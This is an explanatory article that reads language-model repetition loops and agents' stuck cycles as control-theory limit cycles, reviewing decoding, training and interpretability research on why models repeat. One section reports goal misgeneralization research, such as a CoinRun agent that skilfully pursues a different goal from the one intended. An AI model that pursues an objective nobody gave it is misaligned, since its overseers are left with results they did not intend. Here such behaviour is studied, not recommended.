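# Repetition loops and stuck cycles in language models and agents, read as limit cycles

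## Limit cycles, language models and the question of lost control

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Sometimes it starts repeating a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph and does not stop. Agents, which are language models running inside a larger program that carries out actions for them, have a related fault and may send the same failing command dozens of times. Engineers have long known this kind of behavior in other machines. A heating system, for example, can overshoot its target, drop below it and overshoot again for as long as it has power. In control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with self-regulating systems, a limit cycle is a closed, repeating sequence of states that draws in nearby states.

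Treating a language model's repetition loop as a limit cycle suggests looking for what feeds back into the system, what keeps the cycle going and what ends it. It also bears on the AI safety question of whether a system has failed at its task or is competently pursuing a goal nobody gave it, since a system stuck in a loop may be doing either. These faults need different remedies, but the record of the system's actions can look much the same in both cases.

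### An oven that cannot settle

In the widely used textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) describe feedback as a connection between two or more changing systems in which each influences the other. In an oven with a thermostat, for example, the temperature determines whether the heater runs, and the heater changes the temperature. This is a feedback loop, because the output becomes part of the next input. The loop lets the oven recover when someone opens the door, but Åström and Murray warn that feedback can also produce oscillation or runaway behavior.

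The University of Exeter's *Temperature Controllers*, a handout for physics students, works through a domestic oven with realistic numbers. The heating element delivers 4 kW, but holding the oven at 225 °C in a 25 °C kitchen takes only 1.3 kW. The thermostat switches the heater on when the oven is 5 °C below the target, switches it off at 5 °C above, and leaves it as it was in between. (Home heating uses the same rule with a much narrower band, typically 0.5 to 1 °F according to the course notebook *Relay Control*.) The handout's figures imply that the oven would climb toward 625 °C if the heater stayed on, and it would cool to room temperature if the heater stayed off. Because neither setting can hold the oven at 225 °C, the temperature keeps rising and falling. The swings are much wider than the 10 °C band because the hot element keeps warming the oven for a while after the current stops.

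This oven's temperature is not enough to predict what it will do next, because at 225 °C it may be heating up or cooling down. We also need to know how hot the element is and whether the current is on. A system's state is everything that determines what it does next, so the oven's state includes all three. A fixed point is a state that the system maps to itself, so nothing changes once the system reaches it. In a limit cycle, the system keeps changing but repeatedly passes through the same states, and the period is the time, or the number of steps, that one round takes.

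A limit cycle differs from mere repetition because the system moves toward it from nearby states. Åström and Murray illustrate this with an electronic oscillator whose equations have a circle as their solution. If the system starts a little inside or outside the circle, it spirals onto it. A state or set of states that draws the system in this way is an attractor, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up there. A cold oven and an overheated one both end in the same temperature swing, so both starting states lie in its basin.

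Circling is only one way for a controller to fail. Suppose the oven has a better controller, which sets the heater's power in proportion to how far the oven is below target. The swinging stops, but the oven now settles at the wrong value. It has to, because at the target the shortfall is zero and so is the power. The University of Exeter handout gives the remaining error as

shortfall = (target − room temperature) / (1 + gain),

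where the gain measures how strongly the controller reacts. With a target of 225 °C, a room at 25 °C and a gain of 9, the oven comes to rest at 205 °C. More gain shrinks the error, at the price of overshoot and eventually instability. And if someone wires the thermometer backwards, so that the heater comes on when the oven is too hot, every rise in temperature leads to a further rise. That is divergence, or running away. The howl of a microphone with its amplification turned up too high is Åström and Murray's example; in practice some physical limit, here the heater's 4 kW, usually stops the growth.

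### How a language model produces text

Language models read and write tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed and typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, go through a single step. The model takes the text so far, called the context, and computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

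p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the context, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. This creates a feedback loop, because each output token becomes part of the next input. For a model that only writes text, the context is the state of this loop.

The T in the formula is the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support system has four candidate tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. At T = 0.5 the first rises to 87 percent, and at T = 2 it falls to 45 percent. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this system would look up the order every time. People also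 call this temperature zero, although software has to treat it as a special case because the formula would divide by zero. Even greedy decoding may not give identical results on a commercial service, since the way a server groups requests and rounds numbers can shift the scores slightly.

Reasoning models work through a problem in a written chain of thought before they answer. The mechanism is unchanged, because each token of the chain of thought goes back into the context, so a loop can start long before the model gives an answer.

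In an agent, the loop also passes through the outside world. A surrounding program reads the model's output as an action, such as a search or a command, carries it out and adds the result to the context. Hydari and Iqbal write one round as state, output, action, observation, next state. An agent's state includes more than the text in the model's context, because files, databases, web pages and the clock also affect what happens next.

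### Why a greedy decoder must repeat itself or stop

A short proof shows that some looping is unavoidable in principle. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, gives it in the language of control theory. Take a greedy decoder with a vocabulary of V tokens that reads only the last L tokens of the text, and let it break ties the same way every time. The number of different contexts it can ever read is

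N = V + V² + … + V^L,

which is finite. Each context determines the next token, and so it determines the next context. Now let the decoder run for N steps. If it has not produced the special token that ends a text, it has passed through N + 1 contexts, counting the first. There are only N different ones, so at least one has come up twice. Everything that followed it the first time must follow it the second time, and again after that, without end. The decoder therefore stops or enters a cycle. Once the text fills the window, every context has exactly L tokens, so the period is at most V^L.

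The argument does not imply that a model is likely to stop. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that a model can be certain to stop when the decoder samples from its full probability distribution, yet never stop when the decoder considers only part of the vocabulary at each step, because the end token may be excluded every time. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, since it considers only one token at each step.

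The smallest interesting case has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of two:

| Last two tokens | Next token | New last two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 01 |
| 01 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 01 |
| 11 | 0 | 10 |

Starting from 00, the text runs 001010…, and starting from 11, it runs 110101…. Every start leads to the alternation 0101…, a cycle of period 2 between the contexts 01 and 10, so its basin contains all four contexts. If one token is overwritten while the decoder is in the cycle, the decoder returns to the cycle one step later.

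Other rules produce different cycles. If 00 leads to 0, then 00 is a fixed point and the decoder prints zeros forever. If 00 and 01 both lead to 1 while 11 and 10 both lead to 0, the text runs 00110011…, which passes through all four contexts and reaches the maximum period of V^L = 4. Since this last cycle includes every context, there are no states outside it to attract.

Pakniyat concludes from the proof that repetitive looping under greedy decoding follows directly from a deterministic rule acting on finitely many states. This correctly explains why there must be some cycle, but it falls far short of explaining the loops that people run into. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible windows, V^L, is about 10^4699. A decoder that had written a hundred tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^20 tokens. The proof is therefore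 compatible with a model that never repeats itself in any practical length of time, whereas a model stuck on one sentence has a period of perhaps twenty tokens.

The explanation fails even if we allow for the bound being a worst case and counting mostly gibberish. If the next-token rule were a table filled in at random, the first repeated context would come after roughly the square root of V^L steps, which is still on the order of 10^2349. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of realistic contexts at about V × b^(L−1), where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given text. If b is 10, an illustrative guess, there are about 5 × 10^1003 realistic contexts.

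So short loops must come almost entirely from the next-token rule a model learned in training, not from its finite context window. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. When models repeatedly paraphrased a sentence using greedy decoding, they typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few rounds, and the cycles differed between models.

### Where the comparison fits loosely

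The proof assumes a full window that drops its oldest token at each step. Most loops in practice start while the context is still growing, when no state can recur because each context is one token longer than the last. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) formally classifies contexts shorter than the window as transient, meaning that the model passes through them and cannot return. In a window of 100,000 tokens, a twenty-token sentence can appear 5,000 times while the window fills, without any state recurring.

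The oven's swing is the same on the thousandth round as on the tenth, because the oven stores no record of earlier rounds. A language model's growing context holds all the earlier repetitions, and they can change the probability of the next one. Each repetition may make another more likely, or the loop may end without any outside disturbance, which a true limit cycle in a deterministic system cannot do.

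Random sampling makes the comparison with limit cycles even less exact. At any temperature above zero the formula gives every token some probability, so a decoder that draws from the full vocabulary can always leave a cycle. Zekri and colleagues show that such a model, run long enough with a full window, ends up with a single long-run distribution over contexts that does not depend on the prompt. The time this takes depends heavily on the temperature. They trained a tiny model on zeros and ones with a window of three, which gives only 14 possible contexts. It reached its long-run distribution after 30 steps at temperature 2 and after 300 at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

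A cycle under sampling can thus persist only for a time, though possibly for longer than anyone would wait. If the chance of leaving is one in a thousand per round, the loop lasts a thousand rounds on average. But many decoders sample only from the most probable tokens, using top-k or top-p sampling, which Hydari and Iqbal describe. If the decoder discards the tokens that lead out of the loop, the cycle can again continue indefinitely.

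An agent's loop runs partly outside the model. Pakniyat treats an agent as a system that switches between writing text and running a tool, with each tool result causing a jump in the context. The proof for greedy decoders does not cover this system, because the last L tokens alone do not determine the tool's output. The agent may still enter a cycle if a command returns the same error every time. If the error message includes a timestamp, no two contexts are identical, but the agent may still repeat its action.

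Plain text generation differs most from a control system in that it doesn't compare its output with a target. A thermostat compares the temperature with a set value and acts on the difference. Pakniyat calls plain text generation an uncontrolled recursion, and to define error he has to add a separate evaluator that checks the model's claims against the right answers. A model may well have learned to make an equivalent comparison, for instance when it checks its own reasoning, but experiments would have to establish this in each case. Without such evidence, saying that a looping model has lost control assumes that it had control before.

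### Lost control or another objective

In AI safety, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer control an AI system. Here it means, more narrowly, that the system fails to regulate its own progress toward its task. The alternative interpretation is coherent off-target behavior, in which the system competently and adaptively pursues an objective other than the intended one.

A well-studied example of the second kind comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by receiving rewards for what it does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put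 it in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its abilities but earns little reward, because it acts as though it were optimizing something else. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

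The extent to which the agent ignores the coin is less clear than the videos suggest. A player blind to the coin would still often touch it on the way. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often, and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less than such a player would. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), used a different baseline agent, which got the coin 55.50 percent of the time. The ordinary agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and that margin could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. By that comparison, the coin has almost no influence on where the agent goes.

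Langosco and colleagues counted an agent that died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level as a failure of capability. For the study of loops, this exclusion is as useful as their findings. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, make the same distinction more strictly. They require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. Their main example is an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and was penalized repeatedly, which is goal misgeneralization. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability instead.

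By this standard most loops look like failures of capability, but the standard needs a restriction, because any behavior is optimal for some objective. A model that prints one sentence forever is optimal if the aim is to print that sentence as often as possible. Shah and colleagues therefore require a non-trivial task at which the system is close to optimal. Langosco and colleagues use a more formal test. They compute how probable the observed path would be if the system were an agent pursuing one of many possible rewards, and how probable it would be if the system were a "device", a fixed rule with no objective. They count a case as goal misgeneralization only if reward is low and the agent hypothesis fits better. In a small grid world, a program that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent under this test. A program that got stuck when the researchers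 moved its starting point had a probability of 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers can't simply run it on a language model, but the same reasoning applies. If "copy the last sentence" explains a loop as well as any objective does, there is no reason to suppose that the model has an objective.

Watching a system is often not enough to tell which account is right. For example, one oven has the proportional controller from before, with its target correctly set to 225 °C, and settles at 205 °C. Another has an added correction that removes the lasting error, but someone has set its target to 205 °C by mistake. Both thermometers read 205 °C. If the kitchen then cools from 25 to 5 °C, the first oven sinks to 203 °C by the handout's formula, while the second dips and returns to 205 °C. The cooling reveals that the first oven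 regulates poorly toward the right target, while the second regulates well toward the wrong one.

Langosco and colleagues used a similar test to find out which goal the CoinRun agent had learned. It might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, and in ordinary levels the two look identical. They made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, which counts against the wall as its target. The corresponding test for a looping language model is to change a word inside the loop, or remove whatever blocks the next action, and see whether the system finds a new way to the same end or returns to the same loop.

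## Plain text generation that repeats itself

Researchers first studied looping in models that only continue a given text. These models work without tools or a second program, so whatever keeps the loop going must lie in the model, the decoder or the text already written. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2023 and used models far weaker than today's. But some 2026 models still loop when they write long lists of facts, and reasoning models loop in their chains of thought.

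### Searching for probable text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed that searching for the text a language model rates as most probable works badly for open-ended writing. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web documents and had it write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended in a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three times or more.

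| Decoding method | Passages stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k (40 tokens), temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-p (95 percent) | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Beam search keeps several candidate texts at each step and extends the most probable ones, so it searches more widely than greedy decoding. Its loop rate is lower partly because its texts are shorter. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in this paper as nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. GPT-2 was choosing among about twelve on human text and one or two on its own greedy text.

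GPT-2 assigned the repetitive passages a far higher probability than text people had written, so the loops are not caused by a failure to find more probable text. Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

### A loop that strengthens itself

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this rise in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which only about 0.02 percent of sentences directly repeat the one before. Then they took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, copied each one up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

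When a sentence had appeared once before, more than 90 percent of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Further copies almost always raised the probabilities until they leveled off. This effect, called self-reinforcement, was stronger for sentences that had a high probability to begin with, which are the kind that greedy decoding produces.

A greedy decoder enters the loop once the copied token ranks first at every position. Further increases in that token's probability don't change the greedy decoder's output, but they make a sampling decoder less likely to ever pick a different token.

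Xu and colleagues' remedy, DITTO, reverses the feedback, so that a sentence becomes less probable as it recurs. They trained the model further on artificially repeated sentences, penalizing it unless it made each copy half as probable as the one before. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate four-word sequences dropped from 44.2 to 22 percent (human text has 1.1 percent), and the model became slightly better at predicting human text. A later comparison on the same corpus found a much smaller drop, from 32.6 to 28.3 percent, so the size of the effect depends on the setup.

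### When chance ends a loop

How much self-reinforcement matters under sampling is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Let q(n) be the chance that the text leaves the loop in round n, given that it is still looping. The chance that the loop survives N rounds is then

(1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)) × … × (1 − q(N)).

If q, the chance of leaving the loop in each round, is always 5 percent, the loop lasts 1/0.05 = 20 rounds on average. In a second case, q starts at 50 percent and halves every round, because each repeat makes the next more likely.

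| Rounds | Still looping, constant 5% | Still looping, 50% and halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 60% | 28.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 28.9% |

The second loop is much more likely to end early, and half of such loops end in the first round, but about 29 percent never end. One that has lasted ten rounds has only about a 0.1 percent chance of ever ending.

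A self-reinforcing loop can last forever only if q, the chance of leaving in each round, adds up to a finite number over all rounds. This happens when q starts at 1/2 and halves each round, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If q falls more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving N rounds is 1/(N + 1), which shrinks to zero. Every such loop therefore ends eventually, even though it reinforces itself and its average length is infinite.

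Xu and colleagues' ceiling means that a real model probably does not follow the halving rule indefinitely. Suppose q stops falling at the tenth round, at about one in a thousand. Every loop then ends in theory, but the 29 percent that get that far go on for about a thousand more rounds on average. In *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025), loops in the two larger of three models from Pythia, a family of open research models, averaged about 25 tokens per round. A thousand rounds of that length would take 25,000 tokens, more than many programs allow for an answer.

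Top-p sampling can remove even this theoretical chance of leaving the loop. If a 5 percent chance of leaving is spread evenly over a 25-token passage, each copied token has a probability of about 99.8 percent. With p set to 95 percent, the copied token alone exceeds the threshold, so the decoder discards every other token. A loop that lasted 20 rounds on average under full sampling then never ends. Top-p sampling is therefore good at preventing loops while many tokens are still plausible, but poor at ending a loop that has already started.

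Mahaut and Franzon put varying numbers of repeats into Pythia-1.4B's context, then switched from greedy decoding to top-p sampling. Sampling broke the repetition less often when the context held more repeats. With p below 0.5, nearly all continuations still repeated something, but after ordinary text the model often repeated a different passage than it would have under greedy decoding. The worked example assumes that one unexpected token ends the loop for good, but this result suggests that the text may instead land in the basin of another loop.

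### Where the copying comes from

The earliest mathematical explanation, by Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, treats a language model as a Markov chain in which the next word depends only on the current one. Let B be the table of probabilities that one word follows another, n the number of words and ζ the share of entries in B that are not zero, so that on average ζn words can follow a given word. They define the average repetition probability as

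R = Σ tr(B^(2k)) / (ζn)^k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The trace, tr, adds up the chances of returning to the same word after 2k steps, which bounds the chance of going around a k-step loop twice. The denominator reduces the sum more when more words can follow each word. Under greedy decoding only one word can follow, so ζn = 1, the denominator doesn't reduce the sum, and R can grow without limit.

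Fu and colleagues attribute repetition to "high-inflow" words, which many other words strongly predict, so generated text keeps returning to them. They concluded that language itself causes the problem. Their remedy merges strongly linked pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens. In language modeling, this reduced the share of words that had occurred shortly before to 18 percent, compared with 25 percent for temperature sampling alone and 59 percent for greedy decoding.

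A chain in which each word depends only on the one before it explains why texts return to earlier words, but it cannot explain self-reinforcement. In such a chain, the chance of another round is the same after a hundred repeats as after one, as in the 5 percent example. Xu and colleagues raised this objection. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models that use more context, but they assume that the extra context shifts the probabilities randomly, with an average of zero, whereas self-reinforcement shifts them steadily in one direction.

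Later tests also gave evidence against the high-inflow explanation. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that merging only the high-inflow pairs that also repeat within a sentence reduced repetition about as much as merging all of them. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs led to more repetition than merging none.

Their own explanation is that models learn to repeat from repetitive training text. They sorted each of five text collections by how repetitive the texts were, cut each into six parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on every part. Models trained on text with more duplicate word pairs produced more of them, at over ten times the rate in the training text. In a second experiment they randomly hid repeated passages from the model during training. On Wikitext-103 this cut duplicate word pairs in greedily decoded text from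 47.05 to 9.78 percent, while hiding an equal number of random tokens reduced them only to 38.33 percent. Hiding repeated passages also raised perplexity on human text from 21.98 to 28.26.

Models may learn to copy because copying helps them predict ordinary text, where a name or topic that has come up once is likely to come up again. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier mentions of such topic words, the model became noticeably worse at predicting the later ones. Hiding earlier uses of grammatical words made no difference. A model that loops is overusing this ability to copy, which would also explain why it repeats whole sentences when its training text almost never does.

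Other researchers looked for this skill inside the network. Components called attention heads determine which earlier tokens influence each prediction. One type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In the sequence "a b c d e c d e", for example, the head matches the last e to the first e and attends to the c after it, which favors c as the next token. Once the model has written that c, the same head attends to d. Each repetition adds another match in the context for the same continuation, so induction heads are a plausible mechanism for self-reinforcement.

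Copying may not be what starts a loop, though. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human sentences, and under greedy decoding 82 percent led to a loop. They compared these spontaneous loops with loops they induced by showing the model the same passage twice to prompt copying. The output was identical, but the model's internal activity differed. In the spontaneous loops, the model was highly confident from the first round, and many attention heads each contributed a little. Two heads that were active in both kinds of loop reached full strength only at the second repeat. Perhaps something else starts the spontaneous loop, and copying takes over once there is enough text to copy.

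The network also has layers of simpler units, called neurons, between its attention heads. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models and compared every neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept rising as the repetition went on. Setting them to zero reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings. Forcing them on made other texts repetitive, with the model typically finishing its current sentence before going back to copy earlier ones. Forcing random neurons on also caused a good deal of repetition, so loops may also result from general disturbance to the network. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that the neurons they identified account for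 roughly 30 percent of the problem.

The training-data and network explanations may describe two stages of the same process. Blocking the view of repeated words changes the effective training data and also removes the material from which copying heads would develop. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing 17 existing models. Each model was run with greedy decoding and a window of two tokens, as in the small tables of zeros and ones earlier, from 96 random starting pairs. In eight of the models, a large share of the starts ended at one dominant fixed point.

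Training data did not determine which models these were. Pythia-160M and RWKV-4, a model of similar size but different design, were trained on the same text collection, and in both just under half the starts led to the line-break token. Pythia then printed line breaks forever, whereas RWKV-4 always moved on. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the data may determine where the text goes, and something in the network whether it stays there. The study also retested the high-inflow explanation. Compared with tokens of similar frequency, the end points stood out for high inflow in just one of 13 models. They had looked like high-inflow words only because they were common.

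These results hold for very short contexts. With a window of 16 tokens, the fixed points vanished in four of six models. Nobody has yet shown that a model with many two-token fixed points loops more in ordinary use.

### Intervening in a loop

If repetition depended on a few components, editing them should remove it. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Google's Gemma 4 models. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for every numbered entry from 48 to 88. These loops occurred with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which is further evidence that moderate randomness does not eliminate repetition.

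Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons by their influence on the repeated token, then changed small groups permanently and tested the models on new random seeds and prompts. Loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 runs, but the models differed a great deal:

| Model | Edit | Loops in 96 runs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 → 3 |
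| 26B | 3 expert modules | 9 → 6 |

The E4B result is the most convincing, because the chosen edit beat all five random edits of the same size. For the 26B model, the chosen edit did no better than random ones. E2B looped less after its edit but also completed less of its lists. Editing the single neuron mentioned in the title removed all 13 loops on the prompts used to select it, but only reduced loops from six to four on new prompts. The ranking of neurons also varied widely from one loop to the next, even for the same prompt. None of this is evidence of a single "loop circuit", and Lazaridis and colleagues do not claim to have found one.

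They also tested the usual remedy, a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. At a strength of 1.3, it caused E4B to run to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task, with increasingly broken code, because programs have to repeat the same commands. A milder penalty of 1.15 did not cause this problem in that test.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) edits the model's stored context and leaves its weights unchanged. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each earlier token, and its attention heads use them. LoopGuard checks for falling variety, repeated endings and unusually high confidence. When these persist, it deletes the stored data for the repeated passage and keeps the data for the opening instructions and a small sample of the rest. On two small models under greedy decoding,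 this lowered the share of runs that looped from 93.5–100 percent to 1.3–2.7 percent.

The prompts were designed to cause loops, and one set told the model to draft, correct, expand and repeat, so the starting rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The result is still good evidence about what sustains a loop, because removing the record of earlier repeats usually stopped it with the weights and decoder unchanged. But one deletion was seldom enough. LoopGuard intervened almost five times per text on average, which suggests that the models kept returning to loops.

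The researchers also attribute part of the problem to the reuse of stored keys and values. This seems doubtful when the store is complete, because a model that recomputed everything at each step would write the same text, apart from rounding. The explanation is more plausible for systems that save memory by keeping only the tokens that have received the most attention. During a loop, those are the repeated tokens, and one such system looped slightly more often than the complete store on the draft-and-correct prompts.

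### Does a loop serve the training objective?

Loops consist of text that the model rates as highly probable, but standard training doesn't reward the model for producing them. Training minimizes the sum of −log P(next token | preceding tokens) over text written by people, so the score depends only on how well the model predicts what a person wrote next. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, with the learned probabilities unaltered, loops were about as rare as in human text.

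Searching for the most probable text can give repetitive results even with a perfect model. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet 100 heads has almost no chance of occurring, because there are so many mixed sequences. A greedy decoder for this coin would output heads every time. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that something similar holds for language, since people avoid saying what their listeners can already predict.

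*Neural Text Generation With Unlikelihood Training* (2020), by Welleck and colleagues, attributes more of the repetition to training. As *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) summarizes the argument, changing the decoder leaves the faulty probabilities in place. Welleck and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that penalizes probability given to unwanted tokens, such as those already used. Li and colleagues reply that the ordinary objective can't be the whole cause, because it produced little repetition once they kept the model from attending to repeated passages.

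Even self-reinforcement may be sound prediction applied to the wrong text. A web page that has repeated a line fifty times is probably a log file or spam, and the line will probably come again. Laplace's rule of succession, a classical formula for such forecasts, puts the chance of another repeat after n unbroken repeats at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of a break is then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the same slowly falling series as before. This forecast is reasonable for a page that someone else wrote. When the model wrote the fifty lines itself, they are not evidence about any page, but it still predicts the next line as if they were.

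Looping isn't the best way to produce probable text. Each added token multiplies the probability of the whole text by at most one, so a text that stops early is usually more probable than one that repeats a sentence a hundred times. Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search on GPT-2 with 64 or more candidates favored ending the text immediately. If loops resulted from searching well for probable text, a better search should have produced more of them.

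### Repetition as a fallback

A model may also repeat itself because it is uncertain, for instance when asked for facts it has not learned. *From Loops to Oops* (2024), by Maor Ivgi and colleagues, treats repetition as one of several fallback behaviors that appear in this situation. In Mahaut and Franzon's summary of the work, smaller models more often repeat themselves, while larger and more extensively trained ones tend to hallucinate (produce plausible but false statements). If so, larger models may loop less partly because they hallucinate instead, which makes their lack of knowledge harder to notice.

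Later results support the link with missing knowledge but complicate it. Gemma 4's loops arise on lists of facts, and when Lazaridis and colleagues let the two larger models write for longer, the edited versions often fell into endless self-correction instead of verbatim loops. One kept returning to the title of the same television episode, questioning it and starting over. Increasing model size also reduces repetition less reliably than the fallback account might suggest. Li and colleagues found that repetition in Meta's OPT models fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters but little beyond that, and in Mahaut and Franzon's tests Pythia-6.9B looped about as often as Pythia-1.4B.

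Mahaut and Franzon measured high confidence at the start of spontaneous loops, but this does not rule out uncertainty as the cause. A model can be unsure which fact comes next and still assign a high probability to the words of a familiar sentence. Their experiment did not measure uncertainty about facts.

Removing the repetition does not remove whatever led to it. Lazaridis and colleagues also trained a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, on pairs of preferred and rejected tokens at the points where its loops began. Of 181 outputs that had looped before training, none looped afterwards, but 113 still ran to the token limit.

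## Reasoning models that loop on mathematics problems

A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers a mathematics problem, and some repetition along the way is useful, as when it restates conditions, checks earlier results or starts again after a mistake. Looping had become less severe in ordinary chat models as they grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models. Most companies that publish reasoning models recommend running them at a fairly high temperature to avoid looping. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines why these models loop and whether a higher temperature removes the cause.

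### Which models loop

The researchers tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model attempted each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. The researchers counted an attempt as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. A looser rule, ten tokens appearing ten times, would raise the rate for one model from 4 to 49 percent, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as an expression that a calculation needs repeatedly.

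Several of the models are students, meaning that their developers trained them on text written by a stronger teacher model, a process called distillation. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Teacher | Looping under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
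| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | none | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then reinforcement learning | 45% |

Models looped less at higher temperatures, and larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. Under greedy decoding, a student looped in 30 percent of its attempts, while its teacher looped in 4 percent. If the student had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, both would have written the same text and looped equally often. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the model learns.

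QwQ-32B is much larger than its students as well as being their teacher, so its low rate could be a matter of size alone. The table gives some evidence against this. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is as large as QwQ-32B and loops nine times as often, although the two also had different training data. The percentages are also less precise than 1,200 attempts per model might suggest, because 20 greedy attempts at the same problem are close to being copies of one another. But the same pattern appeared on 198 graduate-level science questions, and *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found fewer loops in larger models on AIME 2025. (*Circular Reasoning* (2026) has a conflicting result on model size.)

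Most of the models looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by how often a model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared its greedy attempts at the 20 easiest and the 20 hardest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 13 percent of the easy ones and 51 percent of the hard ones.

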